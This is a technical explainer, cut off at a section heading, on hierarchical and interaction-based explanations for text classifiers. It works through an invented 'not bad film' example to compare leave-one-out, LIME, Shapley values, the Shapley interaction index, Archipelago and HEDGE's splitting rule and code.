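# Hierarchical interaction-based explanations for text classifiers: HEDGE and related methods

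## Why explain a text classifier with phrases as well as words

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as positive and negative for film reviews. A hierarchical explanation of one of its decisions is a tree with the whole text at the top, phrases below it and single words at the bottom. Each piece has a score for its contribution to the decision. In *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020) introduced HEDGE (Hierarchical Explanation via Divisive Generation), which builds such a tree by cutting the text into smaller and smaller pieces. They tested it on film reviews with three types of neural network, and most experiments in this field before 2025 used one or more of the same three.

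A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the words one at a time, updating a running memory, and classifies the text from the state of that memory after the last word. A convolutional network (CNN) slides small filters along the text, each covering a few adjacent words. A transformer, the design behind BERT and today's large language models, uses self-attention to relate every word to every other in parallel. In all three, the output layer computes one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into class probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these powers over all classes. With two classes, logits of 1.73 and 0 give probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15.

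These methods explain a classifier after it has been trained, without changing it. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (Saha, Majumdar and Mitra, 2022), a survey since extended to cover work up to 2025, calls such explanations "post-hoc", and calls those that concern a single input "local". Local explanations can reveal problems that accuracy on held-out texts, though easy to measure, doesn't show. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. An explanation of one prediction showed that it rested on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

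### Scoring one word at a time

That explanation was a single-token attribution, which gives each word a score but gives none to combinations of words. Saha and colleagues describe three ways of computing such scores that researchers still use as baselines: leave-one-out, LIME and the Shapley value. These methods also appear in current software. *Interpreto* (2025), a library for explaining transformer models, offers LIME in a few lines of code. All three methods mask words, either by deleting them from the input or by replacing them with a padding or mask token. They also need a value function, which gives the model's output (a probability or a logit) for each set of unmasked words.

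Leave-one-out is the simplest way to score words. It removes each word in turn, runs the classifier on the remaining text and records how far the output for the predicted class falls. A text of n words takes n + 1 runs. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) applies this to sentiment classifiers, but measures the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label, whereas later papers usually use the predicted label. A negative score means that the model does better without the word. The context cancels or reverses the usual sentiment of many of the words with the most negative scores, such as "skip" in "skip work to see it at the first opportunity" or "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer".

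LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the same paper as the newsgroup example, masks many words at once. It makes many masked copies of the text, choosing at random how many words to keep and then which ones, and the classifier returns a probability for each copy. Each copy's weight falls exponentially with its squared distance from the original text. LIME then selects at most K words, to keep the explanation readable, and fits a linear model to the probabilities by weighted least squares. The model's coefficients are the words' scores. On a laptop, this took under three seconds with 5,000 copies and a classifier of 1,000 decision trees. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the original text, there may be no faithful linear explanation. The user can check how well the linear model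 fits the sampled copies.

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payout among the players who earned it. To apply it to a text classifier, we mask every word, then restore the words one at a time and record how much the output changes with each. A word's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. It also equals a sum over all sets S of other words, where the change in output when the word joins S is weighted by |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!. Here n is the number of words in the text, and the weight is the share of orders in which exactly the words of S come before the word.

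Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME and the Shapley value belong to one family, in which an explanation is a constant plus one number per feature. They proved that only Shapley values in that family satisfy three conditions they considered desirable. One is that the scores add up exactly to the difference between the output on the full text and the output with everything masked. They also found a set of weights that makes a regression like LIME's recover the Shapley values, which LIME's own weights do not do. Calculating Shapley values exactly takes a lot of computation because a text of just 20 words has more than a million possible maskings, so in practice people estimate the values from a sample of maskings.

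*Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) explained the output of FinBERT, a BERT model for financial text, on a sentence reporting strong earnings for the quarter. On a scale from −1 to 1, FinBERT gave this sentence 0.94 and gave −0.04 to a neutral sentence that served as the masked version. The Shapley values were 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for "for this quarter", which add up to the difference of 0.98 between the two scores. The phrase "for this quarter" has a single value because Chen and Guo grouped its three words by hand before the calculation.

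### Three words and eight outputs

The three-word text "not bad film" is short enough to work through in full. Suppose a classifier predicts that it is positive, and let the value function be the probability of positive. The numbers below are made up.

| Words left unmasked | Probability of positive |
|---|---|
| none | 0.50 |
| not | 0.40 |
| bad | 0.10 |
| film | 0.55 |
| not, bad | 0.80 |
| not, film | 0.40 |
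| bad, film | 0.10 |
| not, bad, film | 0.85 |

Leave-one-out scores are the differences between the last row and each of the three rows above it. The output falls from 0.85 to 0.10 without "not", to 0.40 without "bad" and to 0.80 without "film", so the scores are 0.75, 0.45 and 0.05.

The Shapley value of "bad" is the average change in the output when "bad" is added, taken over the six possible orders of the three words. Adding "bad" lowers the output by 0.40 in the two orders where it comes first, and by 0.45 in the order where it follows only "film". It raises the output by 0.40 in the order where it follows only "not", and by 0.45 in the two orders where it comes last. The six changes add up to 0.05, so their average is about 0.008. The same steps give about 0.308 for "not" and 0.033 for "film", and the three values together account for the rise from 0.50 to 0.85.

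LIME's coefficients depend on its random draws and its weights, so the last column gives the coefficients from a simplified version that uses each of the eight maskings once, with equal weight.

| Word | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Equal-weight linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.75 | 0.308 | 0.300 |
| bad | 0.45 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
| film | 0.05 | 0.033 | 0.025 |

By leave-one-out, "bad" is the second most important word and strong evidence for a positive review, but by its Shapley value it hardly matters, less even than "film". Both calculations are correct. Leave-one-out measures the effect of "bad" only in the full text, where "not" is always present. The Shapley value averages over settings in which "bad" lowers the positive score and settings in which it raises it, and here the two effects nearly cancel.

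Neither column has an entry for the pair "not bad". On its own "not" gives 0.40 and "bad" gives 0.10, both on the negative side, but together they give 0.80. This can't be recovered from the Shapley column, because a classifier that doesn't model negation could have identical Shapley values. Such a classifier would start at 0.50 and add 0.308 whenever "not" is present, 0.008 for "bad" and 0.033 for "film", regardless of the other words. The leave-one-out scores add up to 1.25, while the whole text moves the output by only 0.35, so the original classifier must be doing something other than plain addition, but the scores don't show which words are involved. The linear fit misses by 0.20 or more on all eight maskings, which is the sort of failure that Ribeiro and colleagues had in mind.

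The same thing happens with trained models. *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) examines the phrase "used to be my favorite" in a Yelp review. "Favorite" is a strongly positive word, and its coefficient in a simple linear classifier is in the 93rd percentile. Yet leave-one-out and three other word-scoring methods, applied to an LSTM, all rated it negative or neutral. Those ratings are defensible, because if removing "favorite" makes the phrase less negative, a negative score correctly reports the effect of removing it. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) explains the negative leave-one-out score of "interesting" in "not interesting" the same way. But a reader who sees "favorite" marked as negative will probably conclude that the model treats the word itself as negative, when the model may treat it as positive and then reverse its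 sentiment because of the surrounding words.

### What a tree of spans adds

A span is a run of adjacent words, from a single word up to the whole text. A tree adds the missing entries by scoring spans of several lengths. For the invented example, one possible tree looks like this, with the raw output for each span when everything else is masked:

| Level | Spans and outputs |
|---|---|
| Top | not bad film (0.85) |
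| Middle | not bad (0.80); film (0.55) |
| Bottom | not (0.40); bad (0.10); film (0.55) |

Each row divides the text into spans that do not overlap, called a partition. From the bottom row up, two words that lean negative combine into a clearly positive phrase, and "film" adds little. However, the scores no longer add up to a meaningful total. Jin and colleagues regard this as a requirement, because if a phrase's score were always the sum of its words' scores, the phrase would add no information.

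Scoring every combination of words would produce too many scores to be useful. Twenty words form more than a million word groups (sets of words scored together, adjacent or not) and 210 spans of adjacent words, whereas a tree that repeatedly splits the text in two contains only 39 spans. Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018) made this their main argument for trees in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*. Methods already existed for scoring a phrase, but not for choosing which few phrases to show a user.

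A tree can split a phrase in the wrong place. If it cuts "not bad film" after "not", its middle row will contain "bad film" (0.10), and the phrase "not bad" will appear nowhere. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) instead lets users group the words themselves, and participants in its study found the results more useful than those of two automatic methods. That is evidence about what people like to read, but people may well group words differently from the model. A tree computed from the model's outputs is meant to find the groups that affect those outputs.

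Anyone building a hierarchical explanation must first decide how to remove words. Chen and colleagues replace each missing word with a padding token. They also mention substituting words drawn at random from the dataset and averaging the results, which takes more computation. The example uses a score of 0.50 for an empty text for simplicity, but a real classifier given only padding may favor either class. The builder must also choose an interaction score, which measures how much the joint effect of two pieces differs from the sum of their separate effects. HEDGE uses a version of the Shapley interaction index, which averages this difference over the possible combinations of other pieces present. Another decision is whether to start with the whole text and split it or start with the words and merge them. The last is which score to display for each span. It need not be the raw output or use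 the same formula that determined the shape of the tree.

The methods in this line of work differ on nearly all of these points. The work began in 2018 with contextual decomposition (CD), by Murdoch and colleagues, which separates a phrase's share of an LSTM's internal activations from everything else, layer by layer. CD scores phrases but does not arrange them in a tree. Singh and colleagues extended CD to other networks and used it to merge words upwards into a tree. Their method, agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), appeared in 2018 and at a conference in 2019. In 2019 Jin and colleagues objected that CD and ACD scores still depend on the words around the phrase. They proposed sampling and occlusion (SOC), which masks the phrase and averages the effect over many sampled contexts. HEDGE followed in 2020, working from the top down and using only the classifier's outputs. All the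 trees up to this point grouped only adjacent words, a restriction that Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2023) named the connecting rule in *A Hierarchical Explanation Generation Method Based on Feature Interaction Detection*. They dropped it, arguing that self-attention has no such restriction and that many tasks depend on words far apart. For fact-checking, which is one such task, Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives the example of a claim and a piece of evidence that both contain the name "Rodney", where the support lies in the match between the two occurrences.

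## Measuring how strongly two pieces of text interact

Two pieces of text interact when their joint effect on the output differs from the sum of their separate effects. Let f be the value function, and mask the rest of the text. The joint effect is f(both) − f(neither), and the separate effects are f(first) − f(neither) and f(second) − f(neither). Subtracting the separate effects from the joint effect leaves the interaction:

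f(both) − f(first) − f(second) + f(neither)

In the running example, where f is the probability of positive, "not" and "bad" have an interaction of 0.80 − 0.40 − 0.10 + 0.50 = 0.80. If their separate effects (−0.10 and −0.40) added up, the two words together would lower the output from 0.50 to zero, but the actual output is 0.80.

We get the same number by measuring how much one word changes the effect of the other. Adding "bad" lowers the output by 0.40 without "not" and raises it by 0.40 with "not", a difference of 0.80. Adding "not" lowers the output by 0.10 without "bad" and raises it by 0.70 with "bad", which is also a difference of 0.80. Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal (2006) call this quantity the marginal interaction in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*. They read a positive value as a sign that the two pieces complement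 each other and a negative value as a sign of redundancy.

The rest of the text can stay unmasked. If "film" is visible for all four outputs, the interaction between "not" and "bad" is 0.85 − 0.40 − 0.10 + 0.55 = 0.90.

### Averaging over the surrounding text

The Shapley interaction index combines these values into one score. For a text of n pieces, it takes a weighted average of the marginal interaction over every set S of other pieces that could be visible, giving each set the weight |S|!(n − |S| − 2)!/(n − 1)!. The weights add up to 1, and each size of S gets the same total weight. With three words, S is either empty or contains the one remaining word, so each case has a weight of one half. The index for "not" and "bad" is therefore 0.85.

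Like the Shapley value, the formula comes from cooperative game theory. Guillermo Owen proposed it for pairs of players in 1972. As Fujimoto and colleagues recount, Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered it twenty years later, and Grabisch then extended it to larger groups. Grabisch and Roubens (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players in cooperative games*, derived it from three general axioms (linearity, dummy and symmetry) and a more technical recursive one. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) reports the criticism that the recursive axiom was included only to make the answer unique. Fujimoto and colleagues replaced it with a condition on partnerships, which are groups whose members change nothing unless all of them are present. The Banzhaf interaction index instead gives every set S the same weight, although with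 three words this makes no difference.

Here are all three pairs in the running example:

| Pair | Third word masked | Third word visible | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, bad | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| not, film | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| bad, film | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The two zeros are averages of small effects that cancel, so an index of zero doesn't prove that two words never interact. The indices also don't divide up the output. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations* points out that for single words the Shapley interaction index equals the Shapley value. The three Shapley values already add up to the whole rise of 0.35, so the 0.85 for "not" and "bad" can't be a further share of it.

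### Shortcuts for longer texts

HEDGE uses the index to decide where to split the text. It treats each span in the current partition as one piece, even if the span contains several words, so n is the number of spans. With 20 spans, each pair has 262,144 possible sets of other spans. Chen and colleagues therefore consider only m spans near the pair, and set m = 2 in their experiments. If those are the spans immediately to the left and right, only four cases remain. The weight is 1/3 when both neighbors are masked, 1/3 when both are visible, and 1/6 for each of the two cases where only one is visible. Computing one interaction score then takes 16 model outputs, regardless of the text's length. Chen and colleagues note that a larger m improves the results but takes more computation.

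The HEDGE paper justifies the shortcut by assuming that words and phrases usually interact most strongly with their neighbors. But HEDGE only measures interactions between two adjacent pieces, so the shortcut requires a stronger assumption, that distant text doesn't change how those two pieces interact. HEDGE masks every span outside the neighborhood. Near the bottom of the tree, where most spans are single words, the classifier receives at most about four unmasked words at a time. For "I would not say that this is a bad film", HEDGE could score the interaction between "bad" and "film" while "not" stays masked.

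Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, use a different shortcut in their method, Archipelago. Its detection step, ArchDetect, compares every pair of words, adjacent or not, in only two settings, with all the other words visible and with all of them masked. It squares the interaction in each setting and averages the squares. In the running example, "not" and "bad" score 0.725 and the other two pairs score 0.0025 each. Squaring prevents the small interactions from cancelling but discards the sign. The number of outputs grows with the square of the number of words. ArchDetect then merges overlapping pairs into larger word groups.

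This works only if partly masked text doesn't produce important interactions of its own. Tsang and colleagues tested this by adding randomly chosen settings and checking whether the list of strongest pairs changed. For BERT on film reviews, adding a second setting changed the list a lot, but adding further settings changed it little. Researchers still use Archipelago as a comparison method, for example in *H-Sets* (2026), which studies image classifiers. Newer methods for long texts use sparse Fourier transforms to find the few interactions that matter.

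### Probabilities or logits

Whether two words interact can depend on whether the classifier's output is measured in logits or probabilities. Suppose a blank text has a logit of 0 for the negative class, "awful" and "terrible" each add 2, and the logit of the other class stays at 0. In logits, the interaction is 4 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 0. The softmax function turns negative-class logits of 0, 2 and 4 into probabilities of 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98, so in probabilities the interaction is 0.98 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.50 = −0.28. The words look redundant because either one alone raises the probability most of the way from 0.50 to 1, so the second can add little.

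Even the sign of the interaction can change with the surrounding text. If other words add −4 to the logit, the probabilities become 0.02 with neither word, 0.12 with one and 0.50 with both. The interaction in probabilities is now 0.50 − 0.12 − 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.28, so the same two words look complementary, although their interaction in logits is still zero.

HEDGE uses probabilities, while Archipelago uses logits. The choice matters less for "not" and "bad", because the index in the running example is clearly positive either way (about 4.26 with logits). Logits seem better for finding out whether a network does more than add up the separate effects of two pieces. Probabilities are useful for measuring how much a combination affects the model's confidence, but they make strong words that agree look redundant when the model is already nearly certain.

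Logits don't remove all redundancy, because a network can also have diminishing returns before its output layer. In an example from Tsang and colleagues, "bad" and "awful" in a film review are both negative, yet their interaction is positive because each makes the other less necessary. Marking the pair as positive would mislead readers, so Archipelago computes the score it displays with a separate formula, ArchAttribute, which subtracts the output for a blank text from the output with only the word group visible.

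Tsang and colleagues compared such scores with people's sentiment ratings of phrases in film reviews, using the highest and lowest 10% of each method's scores for BERT. The correlation with the ratings was 0.836 for ArchAttribute and −0.018 for the Shapley interaction index, which they could run only on pairs. An interaction score can help decide whether two pieces belong together, but it does not indicate which class they support.

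### What stands in for a missing word

Every interaction score also depends on how the builder removes words. The main options have different weaknesses:

| Way of removing a word | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Delete it | Later words move up, and the remaining words may form a new phrase |
| Replace it with padding or a vector of zeros | Classifiers rarely see padding in the middle of a text during training |
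| Replace it with a mask token | BERT learns this token in its first round of training, but usually doesn't meet it while learning to classify |
| Block the model's attention to it | This works only for models with self-attention |
| Fill the gap with sampled words and average the outputs | The new words have meanings of their own, and each sample takes another run |

A common objection is that masked texts are unlike anything in the training data, so if the output falls, we can't tell whether the missing word mattered or the strange input confused the model. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) reject this version of the objection in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that there is no ambiguity for a particular trained model, because replacing the words changed its output. A model trained on masked texts might have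 responded differently, but that would be a fact about a different model.

They still think there is a problem, because the training data never taught the model how to respond to masked text. Its response therefore depends partly on the random starting weights and its designers' choices. For example, a BERT model might be trained to classify the sentiment of single words. Any explanation that replaces the word with a mask token relies on the model's output for that token alone, which no training example had any bearing on. The explanation then partly reflects the random seed, when people expect it to reflect what the model learned from data.

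In the running example, if the classifier gave the blank text 0.70 instead of 0.50, the index of every pair would rise by 0.10. The ranking of the pairs would stay the same, but "film" would seem to complement both other words. Errors on partly masked texts can also change the ranking, because they affect some pairs more than others.

Hase and colleagues propose training the classifier on masked texts. For each training example, they add a copy that has the same label but keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, chosen at random. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points and made the models much more robust to masking. They also compared five ways of removing words. Some produced stranger inputs than others, but the extra training helped much more than the choice of removal method. This doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing classifier, because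 retraining produces a different model.

Replacing removed words with sampled ones requires no retraining. Lu, Ma and Zhang (2023), in *Asymmetric feature interaction for interpreting model predictions*, compared padding with three kinds of substitute: words from random training texts, words predicted by a general language model, and words predicted by a language model trained on the same dataset. In their example, only the first four words of "the issue of faith is not explored deeply" are kept. Random filling produced "the issue of faith time changer may not", while a language model produced "the issue of faith is not very important". The second text is more natural, but it restores the "not" that was supposed to be removed.

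Lu and colleagues used their own interaction score to rank the words in each text, deleted the top 20% and measured the average fall in the predicted class's probability. A larger fall means the ranking found words that affect the prediction more. On short film reviews (SST-2), random substitutes did best, with average falls of 0.193 for BERT and 0.429 for RoBERTa, a later version of BERT. On longer Yelp reviews, substitutes from language models did best. Padding came last in all four combinations of model and dataset, though by a second measure, based on log-probabilities, it came first for BERT on Yelp. HEDGE also uses padding, so it may have the same weakness, but Lu and colleagues didn't test other replacements in HEDGE itself.

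*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) examined how substitutes distort single-word scores. A BERT classifier rated "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. To score "plot", we compare texts that contain it with texts that have a substitute in its place. In one sample, the classifier gave "plot is fun but brief" a 0.03 probability of being negative and "practice is fun but brief" a probability of 0.51. Much of that difference comes from "practice", but it makes "plot" seem to count strongly against the negative class.

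To address this, Lu multiplies the output for the text with the substitute by a weight between 0 and 1, which is high when the classifier, given the substitute word alone, is unsure of the class. On five datasets, covering sentiment, topics, user requests and whether one sentence follows from another, weighted Shapley values did better than unweighted ones in tests that masked words according to their rank. Random substitutes with weights did best overall for BERT. The rankings still correlated only weakly with one researcher's ranking of the words. On SST-2, the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.23 with random substitutes.

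The formula doesn't divide by the sum of the weights, so a word can get a nonzero score even when replacing it doesn't change the output. For example, if the output is 0.80 with both the original word and the substitute, and the weight is 0.5, the word scores 0.80 − 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40. The tests support using the method to rank words, but the size of a score is hard to interpret.

### Does the interaction have a direction?

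The Shapley interaction index gives each pair a single score. Lu and colleagues argue that a single score hides an important difference, because "funny" may affect "not" more than "not" affects "funny". Their asymmetric Shapley interaction value is meant to score each direction separately. To score the effect of "not" on "bad", it measures how much "bad" adds to the output for every set of visible words that includes "not", then subtracts what "bad" adds when "not" is masked.

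But that difference is again the marginal interaction, which is symmetric. In the running example, the formula weights the case without "film" by 1/6 and the case with "film" by 1/3, so the effect of "not" on "bad" is 0.80/6 + 0.90/3 = 0.43. The effect of "bad" on "not" is also 0.43, and the two effects are equal for any two single words in any text. Yet for "you might not buy the ideas", Lu and colleagues report 0.044 for the effect of "might" on "not" and 0.015 for the reverse. The gap must come from random sampling (500 samples per pair) or from code that departs from the formula.

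In their comparison using BERT on SST-2, their best version caused the average fall of 0.193 mentioned above, compared with 0.106 for Archipelago, 0.093 for the Shapley interaction index and 0.065 for HEDGE. The formula is symmetric for single words, so direction can't explain the advantage, but the weights, the substitutes or the sampling might. The HEDGE figure is surprisingly low, since Chen and colleagues reported 0.479 for BERT on the same dataset, also with 20% of the words deleted.

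*Explanations of Black-Box Models based on Directional Feature Interactions* (Masoomi, Hill and colleagues, 2023) defines a score that does differ by direction. This bivariate Shapley value measures what one word adds when the other is visible, without subtracting what it adds when the other is masked. In the running example, "bad" scores 0.22 given "not", and "not" scores 0.37 given "bad". The score shows how much influence a word keeps when another word is present. It isn't an interaction score as defined here, because two words whose effects simply add up would also get scores above zero.

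That can be useful for spotting redundancy. Masoomi and colleagues explained why a recurrent network (the family that includes LSTMs) classified "The movie is the worst; surprisingly awful" as negative. "Worst" and "awful" each lost their influence when the other was present, so either would have been enough. "Surprisingly" also lost its influence when "worst" was present, but "worst" kept its influence when "surprisingly" was present. The ordinary Shapley values ranked all three words as influential and did not show these dependencies.

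Lu uses another definition in the 2025 paper. It takes a symmetric interaction, measured in log-probabilities, and subtracts the influencing word's average interaction with the rest of the text. The score can therefore differ between the two directions, but only by the difference between the two words' averages. This asymmetry shows which word interacts more on average and adds no information about the particular pair. The paper's experiments tested the weighted Shapley values, so they offer little evidence for or against the directional score.

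### Tests on models with known rules

Nobody knows the true interactions in an ordinary classifier, so Tsang and colleagues tested detectors on four functions of 40 inputs whose interactions were known. They scored how well each detector ranked the interacting pairs of inputs above the others, with 1.0 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for chance. On a function made of products and single terms, most detectors scored 1.0. The other three functions contained parts that switch on only when every input in a set of up to 20 has a particular value. ArchDetect scored 1.0 on these too, while the Shapley interaction index scored between 0.50 and 0.51. However, Tsang and colleagues chose functions whose interactions appear in the two settings that ArchDetect examines. The test therefore confirms that ArchDetect works when its assumption holds, but doesn't measure how often it holds for real text.

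In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) instead trained small LSTMs to recognize strings from artificial languages until the networks made no mistakes, which is good evidence that they had learned the rules. In one language, the first two symbols must be identical and the rest are random. In another, two types of brackets must be correctly nested. A good detector should find the strongest interactions between the first two symbols, or between matching brackets. The score is 1 if it always does and about 0.5 if it guesses.

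| Replacement for removed symbols | Shapley index, identical symbols | Shapley index, brackets | Archipelago, identical symbols | Archipelago, brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Symbols from valid strings | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Symbols from invalid strings | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

The Shapley interaction index's results on brackets ranged from near guessing to near perfect, depending on the replacement. Sampling symbols that fit the visible ones raised its score to 0.99, and swapping each removed bracket for one of the other type raised it to 1.00. The swap keeps the structure of the string while changing every symbol, and it has no obvious equivalent in English. Jumelet and Zuidema conclude that Archipelago consistently fails, although it found the rule about identical symbols with one of the replacements. They also scored its word groups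 with ArchAttribute's formula, so the poor results aren't evidence about ArchDetect alone.

They then used a RoBERTa model that classifies English sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. For this model they could only compare the interactions with a parser's analysis, checking whether each word interacted most strongly with the word it depends on grammatically. They limited sentences to 14 words so that they could calculate the Shapley interaction index exactly. Zeros had been the worst replacement for the index in the artificial languages, but here they gave its best score, 0.75. Two kinds of sampled words gave 0.71 and 0.70, and the padding token, which HEDGE uses, gave 0.67. A simpler method that uses padding scored highest, at 0.76. It removes both words and records the fall in the output, without subtracting their separate effects.

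Jumelet and Zuidema suggest that the reversal may have occurred because results from small artificial languages don't carry over to large language models, or because RoBERTa relies less on grammatical links than they assumed. In either case, a replacement that worked well for one model is not a safe default for another. Anyone building a tree can at least calculate the interactions with two replacements and check whether the same pairs interact most strongly.

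## Splitting the text at its weakest interaction

At each step, HEDGE makes the cut across which the two sides interact least. The value function f is the probability of the class that the classifier predicted for the full text. The algorithm that Chen and colleagues published has these steps:

1. Put the whole text into the first partition as a single span. Start a list of partitions with it, and an empty list of span scores.
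2. In every span of two or more words, try every gap between words as a place to cut, and calculate the interaction score of the two pieces that the cut would create.
3. Make the cut with the lowest score. Leave all other spans as they are.
4. Add the new partition to the list.
5. Score the two new spans by how strongly each one alone points to the predicted class, and add these scores to the list.
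6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until every span is a single word. A text of n words takes n − 1 cuts.

A 20-word text produces 20 partitions and 38 span scores, two for each cut. The list of scores omits only the whole text, whose score can be calculated from the original prediction.

Chen and colleagues write steps 2 and 3 as one minimum inside another. The inner minimum determines where to cut each span, and the outer minimum determines which span to cut next. Suppose the first cut divides a six-word text into two three-word spans, each with two possible cuts. HEDGE finds the lower-scoring cut in each span, then makes whichever of those two cuts scores lower. It leaves the other span for a later step.

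The outer choice, which span to cut next, affects the tree only by changing the scores of later cuts. HEDGE eventually cuts every span of two or more words, so if a cut's score didn't depend on the rest of the partition, the order of the cuts would change the rows of the display but not the tree. But the interaction score averages over nearby spans being masked or visible, and cutting a span gives the spans beside it a shorter neighbor. This changes their scores and sometimes their best cuts.

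In the running example, "not bad film", there are three scores to calculate:

| Step | Possible cut | Calculation | Interaction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not / bad film | 0.85 − 0.40 − 0.10 + 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 1 | not bad / film | 0.85 − 0.80 − 0.55 + 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 2 | not / bad | average of 0.80 and 0.90 | 0.85 |

At the first step, the two pieces make up the whole text, so there are no other spans to average over. The cut before "film" scores lower, so "film" is split off first. At the second step, "not bad" is the only span left to cut. "Film" is now a neighbor, so the score equals the Shapley interaction index of "not" and "bad".

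HEDGE makes this last cut despite the high score because it has no stopping threshold. Its output also omits the interaction scores, so a reader of the finished tree can't tell whether a cut separated two unrelated pieces or broke up a strong phrase because nothing else was left to cut. Implementers can fix this by saving each cut's score and showing it in the tree.

### Lowest is not always weakest

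Chen and colleagues' formula splits the text at the lowest signed interaction score, which they call the weakest interaction even though it can be strongly negative. In "awful terrible film", the redundant words "awful" and "terrible" have an interaction of −0.28, while "film" has no effect, so separating it scores 0.00. The formula therefore cuts between "awful" and "terrible" first, and the tree then contains "terrible film" but not "awful terrible". A rule based on absolute size would separate "film" first.

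The signed rule can be defended on the grounds that complementary words such as "not" and "bad" have to be read together, while redundant words don't, so complementary words should stay together longest. But Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules*, object that without an absolute value HEDGE ignores interactions in which two pieces reduce each other's contributions. The problem is worse for a method that splits text, because the more strongly two pieces reduce each other's contributions, the earlier HEDGE separates them.

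The sign of an interaction also depends on which class the classifier predicts. With two classes, the probabilities add up to 1, so an interaction of 0.80 for the positive class is −0.80 for the negative class. Suppose "not bad" appears in a longer review that the classifier rates as negative because of other words. HEDGE then measures the interaction on the probability of the negative class, gets a score far below zero, and is likely to split the phrase early, even if the classifier handles "not bad" correctly.

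This affects how we should read two examples in the HEDGE paper where an LSTM wrongly rates a positive review as negative. Chen and colleagues attribute the errors to a missed interaction, between "not" and "bad" in one review and between "never" and "fails" in the other (Saha and colleagues reproduce the second review in their survey). That explanation may be right, but the signed rule would also have tended to separate "not" and "bad" early if the LSTM had combined them correctly and other words had outweighed them. To find out which happened, we can calculate the interaction directly from the classifier's outputs on the phrase, each word alone and a blank text.

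Choosing the cut with the smallest absolute score can also fail. In the hypothetical text "charming, not bad, funny", "charming" and "funny" each add 2 to the positive logit, while "not", "bad" and "not bad" have the same effects as in the running example. The cuts after "charming" and after "bad" each score −0.35, because the words on both sides already make a positive prediction likely. The cut between "not" and "bad" scores only 0.21, because it breaks a strong positive interaction but also separates "charming" from "funny", and the two effects partly cancel. The absolute rule would therefore split "not bad" first.

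| Text | Class explained | Cut scores, from left to right | Signed rule cuts first after | Absolute rule cuts first after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not bad film | positive | 0.85, 0.00 | bad | bad |
| not bad film | negative | −0.85, 0.00 | not | bad |
| awful terrible film | negative | −0.28, 0.00 | awful | terrible |
| charming, not bad, funny | positive | −0.35, 0.21, −0.35 | charming or bad (tie) | not |

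With logits, the three cuts in the last example would score 0, 3.99 and 0, so both rules would keep "not bad" together. If we were explaining the negative class instead, the middle score would be −3.99, and only the absolute rule would keep the phrase together. Absolute scores on logits therefore seem better for building the tree, at least when the classifier's logits are close to additive apart from the phrases of interest. Chen and colleagues used probabilities, so their experiments don't test this.

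The two rules also tend to produce trees of different shapes. In a long review, each half may be enough for a confident prediction. If the whole text gives 0.98, each half gives 0.95 and a blank text gives 0.50, the cut in the middle scores −0.42. Cutting a neutral word off the end scores about zero. Of these two cuts, the signed rule selects the one in the middle. The absolute rule selects the one at the end, and may then keep removing neutral words one at a time.

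### The public code

The paper's code is on GitHub in UVa-NLP's *HEDGE* repository. It has scripts for explaining an LSTM, a CNN and a BERT model on IMDB film reviews, with trained models and data to download. The project has 24 commits and no packaged releases. Its requirements date from 2019 (PyTorch 1.2.0 and torchtext 0.4.0, for example), so running it today probably requires setting up an old environment or porting the code.

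The README doesn't state whether the program minimizes signed or absolute scores, and it doesn't explain the neighborhood size m. In the paper, Chen and colleagues consider "m neighbour text spans" and set m = 2, which could mean two spans in total or two on each side. Two in total would require 16 model outputs per interaction score, and two on each side would require 64.

Users can answer both questions with small tests before relying on the results. To test the sign rule, they can replace the classifier with a function that returns the probabilities for "awful terrible film" and see which cut comes first. To test m, they can count the masked texts that the program generates for one cut in the middle of a long text.

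The scripts save the first and last word positions of every span, in order of importance. This output is enough to reconstruct the tree, because each span lies inside a larger one, but not the successive partitions, which also depend on the order of the cuts. A separate option draws the full explanation for one chosen text.

### How many model runs it takes

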